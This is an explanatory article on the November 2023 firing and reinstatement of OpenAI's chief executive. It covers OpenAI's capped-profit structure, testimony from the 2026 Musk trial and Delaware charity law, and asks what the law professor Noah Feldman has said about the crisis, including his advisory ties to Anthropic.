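# Noah Feldman on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

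## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023?

Noah Feldman is a Harvard Law School professor and Bloomberg Opinion columnist who specializes in constitutional law. His view of the OpenAI board dispute is of interest because the dispute was about who held power under a founding document and whether formal authority was enough.

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night the directors had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted to fire him were giving up their seats.

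### OpenAI's structure that month

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. That nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., is a Delaware charity, and in 2023 its board controlled every entity beneath it. As with any charity, its directors must pursue the charitable purpose set out in its founding documents. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's charter, which campaigners quote in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, defines it in more economic terms as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

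The research cost more than the founders had planned for. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need billions of dollars, mostly for computing power and staff, and that it had set up a capped-profit subsidiary under its nonprofit parent to raise the money. Investors and employees could hold stakes in the subsidiary but could earn returns on them only up to a limit, which OpenAI negotiated with each investor in advance. For the first round the limit was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could collect at most $1 billion. Anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

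Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told colleagues in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining". Her email is among the court filings that the technology news site GeekWire used to reconstruct Microsoft's relations with OpenAI.

The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary. Everyone who invested in the subsidiary or worked for it signed papers accepting that the subsidiary's duty to the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a share of the business, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI also declared in the charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is ordinarily the legal obligation of directors to act with care and loyalty for the organisation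 they serve.

By 2023, OpenAI's corporate structure had more layers. The capped-profit subsidiary was now OpenAI Global, LLC. Microsoft owned a minority of it, and a holding company for employees and other investors owned the majority. The nonprofit parent controlled both OpenAI Global and the holding company through another company that it owned.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in 2021, and added $10 billion in January 2023, for a total of about $13 billion. Its returns were also capped. In a January 2023 memo, Microsoft's management gave its board a target of $92 billion, roughly seven times the money invested. California Insider reports that this figure was to grow by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it, enough to double it in under four years.

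Despite all this, Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. But under the 2019 agreement, certain "Major Decisions", including mergers and changes to the company's structure, needed the consent of investors who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had supplied 85% of the total, so it effectively had a veto over these decisions. The rights that GeekWire describes did not include choosing directors or the chief executive.

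OpenAI has since replaced much of this arrangement. According to its page *Our structure*, the nonprofit parent has been the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025, and the business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Its shareholders own ordinary stock, with no cap on their returns.

### The six directors

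Three board members, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left earlier in 2023 and nobody had replaced them. Of the six who remained, three worked at OpenAI and the other three were independent directors, who owned no part of the company.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Part in the removal | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Lost his post and his seat | Chief executive again; back on the board from March 2024 |
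| Greg Brockman | President and chair of the board | Lost his seat | President again, without a seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted for it | Off the board; left OpenAI in 2024 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Voted for it | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted for it | Off the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Voted for it | Off the board |

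### 17 to 22 November

The four had made up their minds by Thursday 16 November. They all signed a document that day, according to The Verge (2026). That night they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive, which gave her less than 24 hours to prepare.

At noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman that they were removing him, and the company announced it publicly at once. OpenAI (2023) stated that after a "deliberative review process" the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's work. The directors gave no example. Brockman was to step down as chairman but keep his job. Instead he resigned within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a handful of other researchers.

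Microsoft learned of the decision too late to object, though accounts differ on how late. *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) repeats an Axios report that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had one minute's warning before the news was public. The court filings suggest he had slightly more, as Murati telephoned him and his technology chief, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board spoke to Altman. By either account, nobody had consulted them. Nadella was calm in public, and in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) he said he was committed to the partnership "and to Mira and the team".

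On Saturday Microsoft began preparing a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could take in Altman and anyone who came with him. That evening Nadella forwarded Altman a message about it from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and senior lawyer. Smith's staff had drawn up the papers and could file them when the state office opened on Monday.

Sutskever later testified that after the firing, OpenAI's remaining board members also met with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He said he was "not excited" by the idea, and the merger did not happen.

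On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman returned to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati, the interim chief executive, wanted to rehire them both. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who was the second person to hold the post in three days. Nadella announced the same night that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

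By Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated the two men and then resigned. Later counts put the total at 745. Sutskever, who had helped to organise the firing, also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in it. Nadella told Bloomberg that Microsoft would welcome anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI, and that he wanted changes in how OpenAI's board worked.

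The settlement came on Tuesday 21 November. Shear spent part of the day talking to the remaining directors, while Altman discussed possible new ones by text message with Nadella, Scott and Smith. By evening Altman was proposing a board of three. D'Angelo would stay, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, would join. Altman would return as chief executive but not sit on the board, and he accepted an investigation into his conduct. OpenAI announced the deal late that night. Formally the old directors chose their successors, as Taylor later pointed out in court. Fortune (2023) reported on Wednesday 22 November that Altman was back and that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were off the board.

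### What is known of the board's reasons

During the crisis, people outside OpenAI knew little more than the phrase about candour. GeekWire reports that Nadella, whose company had billions at stake, testified in 2026 that he never got a specific explanation beyond it. Courthouse News reports in *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* that he had gathered from what board members told him that there might be some "jealousies".

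On 8 December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the first formal inquiry, which Altman had agreed to. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but no full report. WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. It concluded that the directors' public statement had described their decision and reasons accurately, and that they had acted within their "broad discretion". It also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. O'Brien and Hadero recorded that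 Taylor, by then chair, told reporters the old board had acted in good faith.

These findings are more favorable to the old directors than their defeat might suggest. But the summary comes from the board that replaced them, and outsiders cannot check it against the evidence. Zilis complained in court that the firm had never told the public what really happened. She is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

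Much more detail came out in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, a co-founder who had left the board in 2018, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. His lawyers used the 2023 firing to attack Altman's honesty, so the people who had fired him had to explain why under oath.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote, Reuters reports in *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He set out his case in a 52-page document for the board. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says that he first discussed the matter with the independent directors, and that one or all of them then asked him to collect supporting screenshots.

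Toner's account fits this. She testified that the process started when Sutskever came to her with his worries, and that there was "no single cause". In testimony quoted by Newsday (2026), she said the directors saw a pattern in Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Another director who voted to remove Altman spoke of a "toxic culture of lying", according to *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026).

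The clearest example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner and McCauley had no advance notice and found out from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley called this "extremely concerning". Toner was less surprised because she "was used to the board not being very informed", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's (2026) account of her testimony. Altman said that ChatGPT was a research preview built on existing technology, and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release itself.

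The Verge reports that much of the material in Sutskever's document came from Murati, and she testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and the next person the opposite. Yet she also testified that she had wanted him to stay. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that the company would fall apart. She could have thought Altman was deceptive and still considered the board's process, which she said nobody could trust, the greater danger.

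The accounts differ most on whether the firing was about AI safety. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Sutskever thought Altman was bringing products to market too fast, without weighing the risks. But WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner complained in a 2024 podcast that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. Most likely, the directors acted because they had stopped believing what Altman told them, not because any single product or discovery alarmed them. Safety was one of the subjects on which they depended on his word.

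Altman rejects the charge. He testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and attributed the trouble to "misunderstandings". ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* also quotes him as testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." Fortune (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It therefore did not reach the merits of his case or have to choose between Altman's account and those of his former colleagues.

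## What has Noah Feldman said about the crisis?

Feldman has no known column, interview or other remark on the firing or return of Sam Altman, though he writes often for Bloomberg and hosts a podcast, so he may have discussed it somewhere. His known texts do not address whether the board had the authority to act, how its duty to the mission compared with investors' interests, how much leverage Microsoft had, or what the episode means for nonprofit control.

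### His remarks to TIME

The closest Feldman has come to commenting on the crisis is a few sentences in a TIME article from late May 2024, six months later, which examined whether Anthropic could suffer the same kind of breakdown as OpenAI. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, recalled that investors and clients had asked him this during the crisis, and that he had told them it could not happen. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that watching OpenAI's troubles had made him feel Anthropic's structure "was the right approach".

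The TIME article quotes Feldman because he had been an outside consultant to Anthropic when it was first working out how to govern itself. He was discussing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors. "Nothing exactly like this has been tried, to my knowledge," he said. He added that "even the best designs in the world sometimes don't work", but that a lot of thought had gone into this one and he had "great hopes that it will succeed".

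Feldman was more careful than Israel, since he did not promise that Anthropic was safe from a similar crisis. Anthropic had already expressed the same caution in its September 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which called the trust an experiment and said the company was not ready to offer it as an example for others. Feldman's remarks show that he thought a careful design could still fail, but not whether he thought OpenAI's design was bad or its directors had used it badly.

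The trust's design is weak evidence of what Feldman thought OpenAI lacked. Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021 and announced the finished one two months before OpenAI's directors fired Altman. Feldman was also one of several advisers, and the published accounts do not say which features were his idea.

### His views on governing technology companies

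Feldman has said much more about who should control technology companies in general. The work described here is context for his interest in that subject, but he doesn't comment on the OpenAI board in any of it.

Feldman's best-known contribution is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. His official Harvard Law School biography, *Noah Feldman*, credits him with having "conceived and architected" it. In 2018 he took the idea to Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, and later presented it to the company's directors at Mark Zuckerberg's invitation. He reasoned that Facebook was under pressure to prevent morally repugnant outcomes, and that governments deal with a similar problem by giving independent courts the power to decide. He thought Facebook could do the same by creating, in effect, a supreme court for speech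 on its platform. Zuckerberg approved the plan that November, and the first members were announced in 2020.

Like a court, the Oversight Board has a limited job. It can overrule Facebook about a particular post and recommend changes to the rules on content, but it cannot dismiss Zuckerberg, choose directors or stop a product launch. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the equivalent powers at OpenAI in 2023. Both bodies were supposed to hold a powerful company to something other than profit, but the Oversight Board's record provides little evidence about what happens when such a body tries to remove the person in charge.

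In March 2023, eight months before the crisis, Feldman discussed AI in *Ethics in the Age of AI*, a Bolster webinar for business leaders. He appeared with Seth Berman, a former prosecutor and his partner in the consultancy Ethical Compass. Feldman started from the premise that people cannot help treating a chatbot as a person. He had given ChatGPT his constitutional law exam, and it had invented court cases and described them with complete confidence. He knew it was a machine but still felt that it had lied to him.

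He concluded from this that customers and the government will treat a company's AI as though it were the company, because they will want a human being to answer for what it does. If there is no person behind the machine, he said, "they'll find a person and that person may be you". When an audience member asked for a precedent, he pointed to the American railroads of the late 19th century, which caused new kinds of accidents. Courts had to decide who should bear the cost, and they held the railroad companies liable for far more than they would have held the owner of a toll road.

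Feldman also expected the history of social media to repeat itself with language models. Users write the posts on social media, but the public, and eventually legislators, came to blame the platforms for them. He thought language models would raise the same worries about misinformation, radicalization and bullying, and that it would be harder to deal with them because AI systems would increasingly respond to one another. He gave the example of a secondhand paperback on Amazon priced at a thousand dollars because two sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other. Neither seller wanted that price, and a customer had no way to make a reasonable offer.

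Feldman did not assume that courts would settle such matters quickly. The Supreme Court was then considering whether Google could be liable for the videos YouTube recommends. After following the oral argument, he predicted the justices would "duck" the issue because they realized how little they knew about a question with major consequences. They avoided it in their ruling that May.

A few days after the webinar, Feldman (2023) turned to regulation in *Regulating AI Will Be Essential. And Complicated*, published on 2 April. He predicted that calls to pause AI development would fail, but he thought AI would need rules, as every technology with comparable power to transform society had. He wrote that one had to decide who should make the rules, and if government, which part of it, before deciding what they should be. In its headline for the column, Bloomberg Opinion suggested that regulating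 AI might require a new federal agency.

OpenAI had put the directors of a charity in charge, but Feldman opens the column by treating the choice of regulator as a problem for society at large. He was also helping companies design internal checks at the time, which suggests he saw some use in them. Regulation could complement those checks, with an agency setting minimum standards for every developer and a company's own board or trust handling decisions the rules did not cover.

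His other relevant column is about a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, not how the company is run. In December 2023, a month after Altman's return, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train their models. Feldman argued that AI companies should have to pay for the information they use. He recognized that copyright law was poorly suited to this because it most easily punishes literal copying, so the newspaper's case would be weaker if a model summarized an article in different words. Yet good enough summaries could still put the newspaper out of business, leaving no one to report the news. He wanted the courts to consider that danger, and Congress to act if they didn't.

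The column shows that Feldman was writing about OpenAI within weeks of the crisis and was willing to criticize how it did business. He looks to judges and legislators for remedies, not to OpenAI's directors, as one would expect in a column about copyright. This is not a verdict on the board.

### His ties to AI companies

Feldman has also advised some of the companies that his subject concerns, including Anthropic. A note to Anthropic's announcement names Feldman and Berman among the people who gave "immeasurable assistance" in designing the trust and in "red teaming" it, which means looking for ways it could fail or be defeated. Three weeks before the crisis, the company's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), confirmed in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that they and Anthropic had "worked closely" with the two men.

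Neither source gives dates for the work. Anthropic tested and improved the legal structure between the first version in 2021 and the announcement in September 2023, so Feldman most likely worked on it during that period. By May 2024 TIME was calling him a former adviser, but it is unclear whether he was still advising Anthropic during the crisis.

Anthropic may not have been Feldman's only client in AI. In the March 2023 webinar, he spoke of "working directly with some of the companies that are creating the present AI", without naming them. He also said that he and Berman advised several social media companies, mostly large ones. Berman said that some clients wanted help with a specific decision, such as whom to do business with, while others wanted a governance structure built from scratch to deal with a risk inherent in their business. The purpose in those cases, he said, was to make sure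 the company did not "become evil" in the eyes of its founders and others.

Harvard Law School's biography of Feldman lists Facebook and eBay as clients of Ethical Compass and says that he still advises Facebook. It does not mention Anthropic. Facebook's parent company, Meta, also develops AI models, so Feldman has had ties to at least two of OpenAI's competitors.

These ties matter when reading Feldman on OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers, staff and investment. During the crisis, Anthropic's backers wanted to hear that its structure was sounder than OpenAI's, and OpenAI's directors were talking to Anthropic about a merger. If Feldman had blamed OpenAI's structure in print that week, he would have been criticizing a rival of a company he had advised and indirectly recommending his own work. The same connection would have made a defence of the structure more persuasive. His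 hopes for Anthropic's trust call for similar caution, because he helped create the trust.

This does not show that his work for Anthropic has influenced what he writes. His column on the New York Times suit is some evidence that it has not, since a duty to pay for news would cost Anthropic money as well as OpenAI. His experience is also valuable. Few commentators on the governance of AI companies have helped to design it, and having looked for weak points in one company's structure, he may be quicker to see them in another's.

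It is unclear whether Feldman told Bloomberg's readers about his connection to Anthropic when he wrote about AI. The connection was not secret. Anthropic had publicly thanked him three months before his column on the New York Times suit appeared, and TIME described his role when it quoted him. But the biographical line under a newspaper reprint of that column says only that he is a Harvard law professor and a Bloomberg Opinion columnist. Newspapers often shorten such lines, so Bloomberg's own version could have included a disclosure.

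Feldman has kept up with the academic debate about these structures. Fried and Reiter thank him for his comments on their 2026 paper, which they summarize in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). They argue that Anthropic's structure makes a damaging clash between its business and the guardians of its mission much less likely. Scholars routinely thank colleagues who disagree with them, so the acknowledgement is not evidence that Feldman agrees with them.

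## Was the board entitled to fire Altman, and whom did it have to serve?

Without a view from Feldman, this section must rely on OpenAI's documents and the law of Delaware, where the nonprofit parent is incorporated. The directors almost certainly had the power to dismiss Altman. Whether they used it as their duties required is less certain, and no court has ruled on that.

### The power to dismiss him

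Directors of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders, who can vote them out. OpenAI's nonprofit parent has none. Its certificate of incorporation and bylaws are in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general. Under the certificate, the corporation has no stock and no members. The bylaws, somewhat inconsistently, make the sitting directors its only members. Either way, nobody outside the board had a vote. The directors chose one another and could remove one another with or without cause, and the board controlled everything the corporation did.

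The bylaws also suggest how four directors could act without warning the other two, Altman and Brockman. A special board meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director by telephone or email. But when the directors acted as members, they needed neither a meeting nor notice if enough of them to carry the vote signed a written consent. Four of the six could therefore remove Altman and Brockman from the board and then, as the whole board, dismiss Altman as chief executive. The document the four signed on 16 November may have been a consent of this kind.

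OpenAI could have amended these rules between 2017 and 2023. But David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk in 2026, found that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could fire the chief executive until October 2025. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) summarises his analysis.

The charity's board had authority over the business Altman ran, even though that business was several layers below the charity. Three scholars of nonprofit law, Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, explain how in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*. The nonprofit parent exercised control through OpenAI GP, which was the general partner of the holding company and the manager of OpenAI Global. A general partner or manager has the right to run the business, regardless of who invested in it. Microsoft's veto did not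 cover the choice of chief executive.

Delaware courts are also reluctant to interfere in such decisions. The State of Delaware lists hiring and firing executives among the matters that the "business judgment rule" protects. If most directors have no conflict of interest and they act in good faith and with due care, a court will not overturn their decision, even if it proves unwise. Courts treat charities similarly. Potter Anderson's *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery* (2014) describes a case in which a director expelled by the board of the Sudan Relief Fund lost after arguing that his colleagues had broken the bylaws and their duties to the fund.

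In LegalTech News in January 2024, lawyers at Foley & Lardner criticized almost everything about how the directors handled the firing, but agreed that the board had the legal power to fire Altman.

### What a charity's directors owe, and to whom

Directors in Delaware have two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves reasonably before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Section 114 of the state's corporation code applies most of the code to nonprofits without stock, and the courts hold the directors of charities to standards developed for businesses.

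The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby*, from 1991. Fred Kirby was the last surviving member of his family's charitable foundation. He elected his wife and children as members without telling his fellow directors, and the new members voted his siblings off the board. The ousted directors sued him, and Delaware's attorney general also argued against him.

The court let the new board stand. It held that judges cannot second-guess the wisdom of a charity's decisions any more than those of a business, and it agreed that nobody had shown any financial harm to the foundation's beneficiaries. But it also said that because a charity exists for a limited purpose, the people who control it, unlike business directors, have a duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. Any act that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the purpose or endangers the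 assets is ultra vires, meaning beyond the charity's legal powers.

The ruling suggests that secrecy alone would not have invalidated the vote against Altman. Kirby had concealed what he was doing, but the court refused to undo it because he had the authority to do it.

OpenAI's purpose has changed. Its 2015 certificate of incorporation referred to funding AI research and to technology that would benefit the public. In April 2020, OpenAI amended the certificate to state its present aim, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both versions state that the corporation does not exist for anyone's private gain.

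The charter's statement that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" describes the directors' legal duties loosely. They owe those duties to the nonprofit corporation in light of its purpose, and an ordinary member of the public cannot sue them for neglecting humanity. But the statement is accurate about whom the charity is meant to benefit. Altman likewise testified to a Senate committee in May 2023 that directors had to perform their duties to further the mission, and that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

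The operating agreement of the subsidiary in which Microsoft held its stake warned investors to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Microsoft treated the arrangement as a selling point. On 10 November 2023, a week before the firing, its president, Brad Smith, asked a conference in Paris whether people would rather get their technology from a nonprofit or from a company that one person controls. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* took this as a dig at Meta.

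### Could the mission justify destroying the company?

During the crisis, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. The employees' protest letter quoted her remark. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever confirms the gist of it and says he thinks she put it even more directly.

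As a statement about charities, the remark is defensible. A charity founded to cure a disease would not have failed if it closed because someone else had found the cure. OpenAI's charter similarly treats the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others achieve it. In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The 2015 certificate provides for the corporation's dissolution, requiring that any assets left after its debts are paid go to another charity or to government for a public purpose. Brockman said in 2019 that the "true mission" was for AGI to go well for the world, whether or not OpenAI built it.

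But *Oberly* also requires directors to protect the charity's assets, and the nonprofit's main asset was its control of a company that investors were about to value at $86 billion. A charity may use up its assets to advance its purpose, but if it lets them collapse in value, it needs some reason to think that doing so will advance that purpose.

In November 2023 such a reason was hard to find. Most of the staff were threatening to move to Microsoft, where they could have continued much the same work without a charity in control. A merger with Anthropic, which the directors discussed, would have been closer to what the charter described, but the charter's promise applies only to a project that is close to AGI. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no. He was probably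 right on both points. The directors took Altman back rather than let the company collapse, so a court would have had only a remark made in an argument to consider.

More broadly, the Foley lawyers said they had "doubts" that the law allowed the board to put the interests of "all of humanity" first, to the exclusion of the subsidiary's investors and employees. They cited no authority, and *Oberly* supports the opposite view, since it requires a charity to be managed for its beneficiaries. The investors and employees had also agreed in writing that the charter came before their returns.

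Other arguments support Foley better. The nonprofit ran the subsidiary through OpenAI GP, and under Delaware law whoever manages such a company can owe duties to its investors as well. But the law lets the parties limit those duties by contract, and OpenAI's agreements put the mission first. Foley also called humanity's interests "difficult to ascertain". That difficulty is a serious problem, because directors who serve everyone can justify almost anything, and a judge would struggle to prove them wrong.

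The board also needed money and staff to pursue the mission. Not for Private Gain, which strongly supports nonprofit control, says that directors may consider investors and employees whenever doing so advances the charitable purpose. By that standard, the board should have thought hard about the planned sale of employees' stock, which the firing derailed. If the directors overlooked it, they were careless about how to achieve their purpose, but not disloyal to it.

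### Loyalty and care in the decision itself

Disloyalty usually means that directors have served their own interests, and Foley saw no sign that any of the four stood to gain from the firing. The three independent directors owned no part of the business, and the firing put Sutskever's equity at risk.

OpenAI's lawyers later looked for a different motive when they questioned Sutskever. They brought up an article that Toner had published in October 2023, which he remembered as praising Anthropic. He said he had talked to Altman about asking her to leave the board and had at one point supported the idea. The lawyers also asked about her association with Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to Holden Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, works at Anthropic. A director who fired a chief executive to save her own seat, or to help a rival, would breach her duty of loyalty. But these questions do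 not show that Toner did either, and she needed three other votes to fire Altman.

The reason she gave was proper. In a letter to California's attorney general, the campaign group Public Citizen quotes her as saying that the decision was about the board's "ability to effectively supervise the company". Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argue that, if so, the directors were acting responsibly, because they could not tell whether Altman was serving the charity's purpose unless they could supervise him. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees the staff without managing the organisation itself, and may fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

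The directors are more vulnerable on the duty of care. Foley doubted that the board had properly considered the relevant information. The firm pointed to the surprise firing, the exclusion of Brockman, the two interim chief executives in three days and the lack of a plan for how staff and investors would react.

Sutskever's deposition adds to those doubts. Most or all of the screenshots in his document for the board came from Murati, and he did little to check what she told him. He repeated her account of why Altman had left his job running the start-up investor Y Combinator. She had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also wrote, without asking Brockman, that Brockman had "essentially" been fired from the payments company Stripe. He said that checking "didn't occur to me".

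One of the most serious accusations had the same weakness. Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released a model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely said that it did not need one. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But Sutskever, whose document had raised the matter with the board, testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had relied on Murati, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

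He also called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. In testimony quoted in *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he criticised his colleagues for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good". Foley had left open whether the directors consulted anyone before they acted, and this testimony indicates that they did. Delaware courts look favourably on boards that take competent, independent advice, so having a lawyer helps the directors, though less so if the advice was poor. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, reported that outside experts thought poor governance was a more likely cause of the trouble than bad lawyers.

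The directors would probably still have won in court. Delaware judges generally find a breach of care only when directors have been grossly negligent, so a judge could have upheld the decision even while thinking it badly prepared. The directors had also heard months of complaints from two senior executives and had themselves learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. WilmerHale criticised their haste but concluded that they had acted within their discretion.

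### Who can enforce the duty

Few people could have brought such a case. During the crisis, the nonprofit lawyer Alexander Reid told Reuters that only judges or state attorneys general could force OpenAI's board to change (republished by his firm, BakerHostetler, 2023). Two attorneys general have authority over the charity, Delaware's because OpenAI is incorporated there and California's because its assets are there.

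Fellow directors can usually sue as well. Under *Oberly*, ousted directors may ask a court to review their removal, so Altman and Brockman might have had a case. But the court would have considered only harm to the charity or private benefit to the people who removed them, not harm to Altman's career. Altman also had quicker ways to get his job back, because the staff and Microsoft supported him.

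Donors generally have no right to sue a charity for straying from its mission. Dana Brakman Reiser, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, explained when Musk first sued in 2024 that a gift stops being the donor's property once it is made. A donor can keep a right to sue over how a particular gift is used by writing it into the terms, but that right does not cover whether the charity is following its overall mission. The rule protects charities with controversial aims from suits by opponents and competitors. It also leaves enforcement to attorneys general, who have small budgets and, in this case, would face several angry billionaires. She thought Musk was "the wrong person" to bring the claim, but was not sure that anyone else would.

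The federal court applied this rule to Musk early on. It dismissed claims seeking money for the nonprofit, ruling that he had no standing to pursue remedies on its behalf, according to a filing by OpenAI (2026) shortly before the trial. The court also refused to block an early version of OpenAI's restructuring. Musk dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. The remaining claims were breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. He still wanted the damages, about $150 billion according to DW, to go to an OpenAI nonprofit, and he wanted Altman and Brockman removed.

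The jury rejected all three counts in May 2026 because Musk sued too long after the alleged harm. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, saying substantial evidence supported it.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) describes a verdict form that did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves, or whether Microsoft had helped. The jurors did not have to judge Altman's firing, because it happened after all three cut-off dates and was not one of Musk's claims.

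Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the result set "a precedent to loot charities", the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported. It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. On appeal, he would first have to show that he sued in time.

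## Why did the board lose, and what does that show about nonprofit control?

On Monday 20 November 2023, OpenAI's directors still had every legal power they had used the previous Friday, but they did not control the staff and computers that OpenAI depended on. Most of the staff were threatening to leave, and Microsoft owned the computers.

### What each side controlled

The board controlled the legal entities, and through them OpenAI's name, contracts and existing models. It could appoint chief executives and refuse to resign for as long as it liked, because nobody outside it had a vote. But OpenAI needed skilled researchers and enormous computing power to produce its next model, and the directors could not compel anyone to supply either.

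Microsoft supplied the computing power and most of the money. But Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment*, reported that Microsoft had wired only a small part of the sum it promised in January 2023. Much of the investment was in cloud computing, released in instalments. OpenAI was earning about $80 million a month, but Fortune (2023) thought it unclear whether the company could survive without more of Microsoft's cash. Stuttaford (2023), in *AI: Corporate Governance*, quotes a Bloomberg report that Microsoft also owned the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained its models.

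Cutting OpenAI off would also have hurt Microsoft, which had built OpenAI's models into Windows, Office and GitHub. According to GeekWire, Nadella later testified that Microsoft could not afford two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

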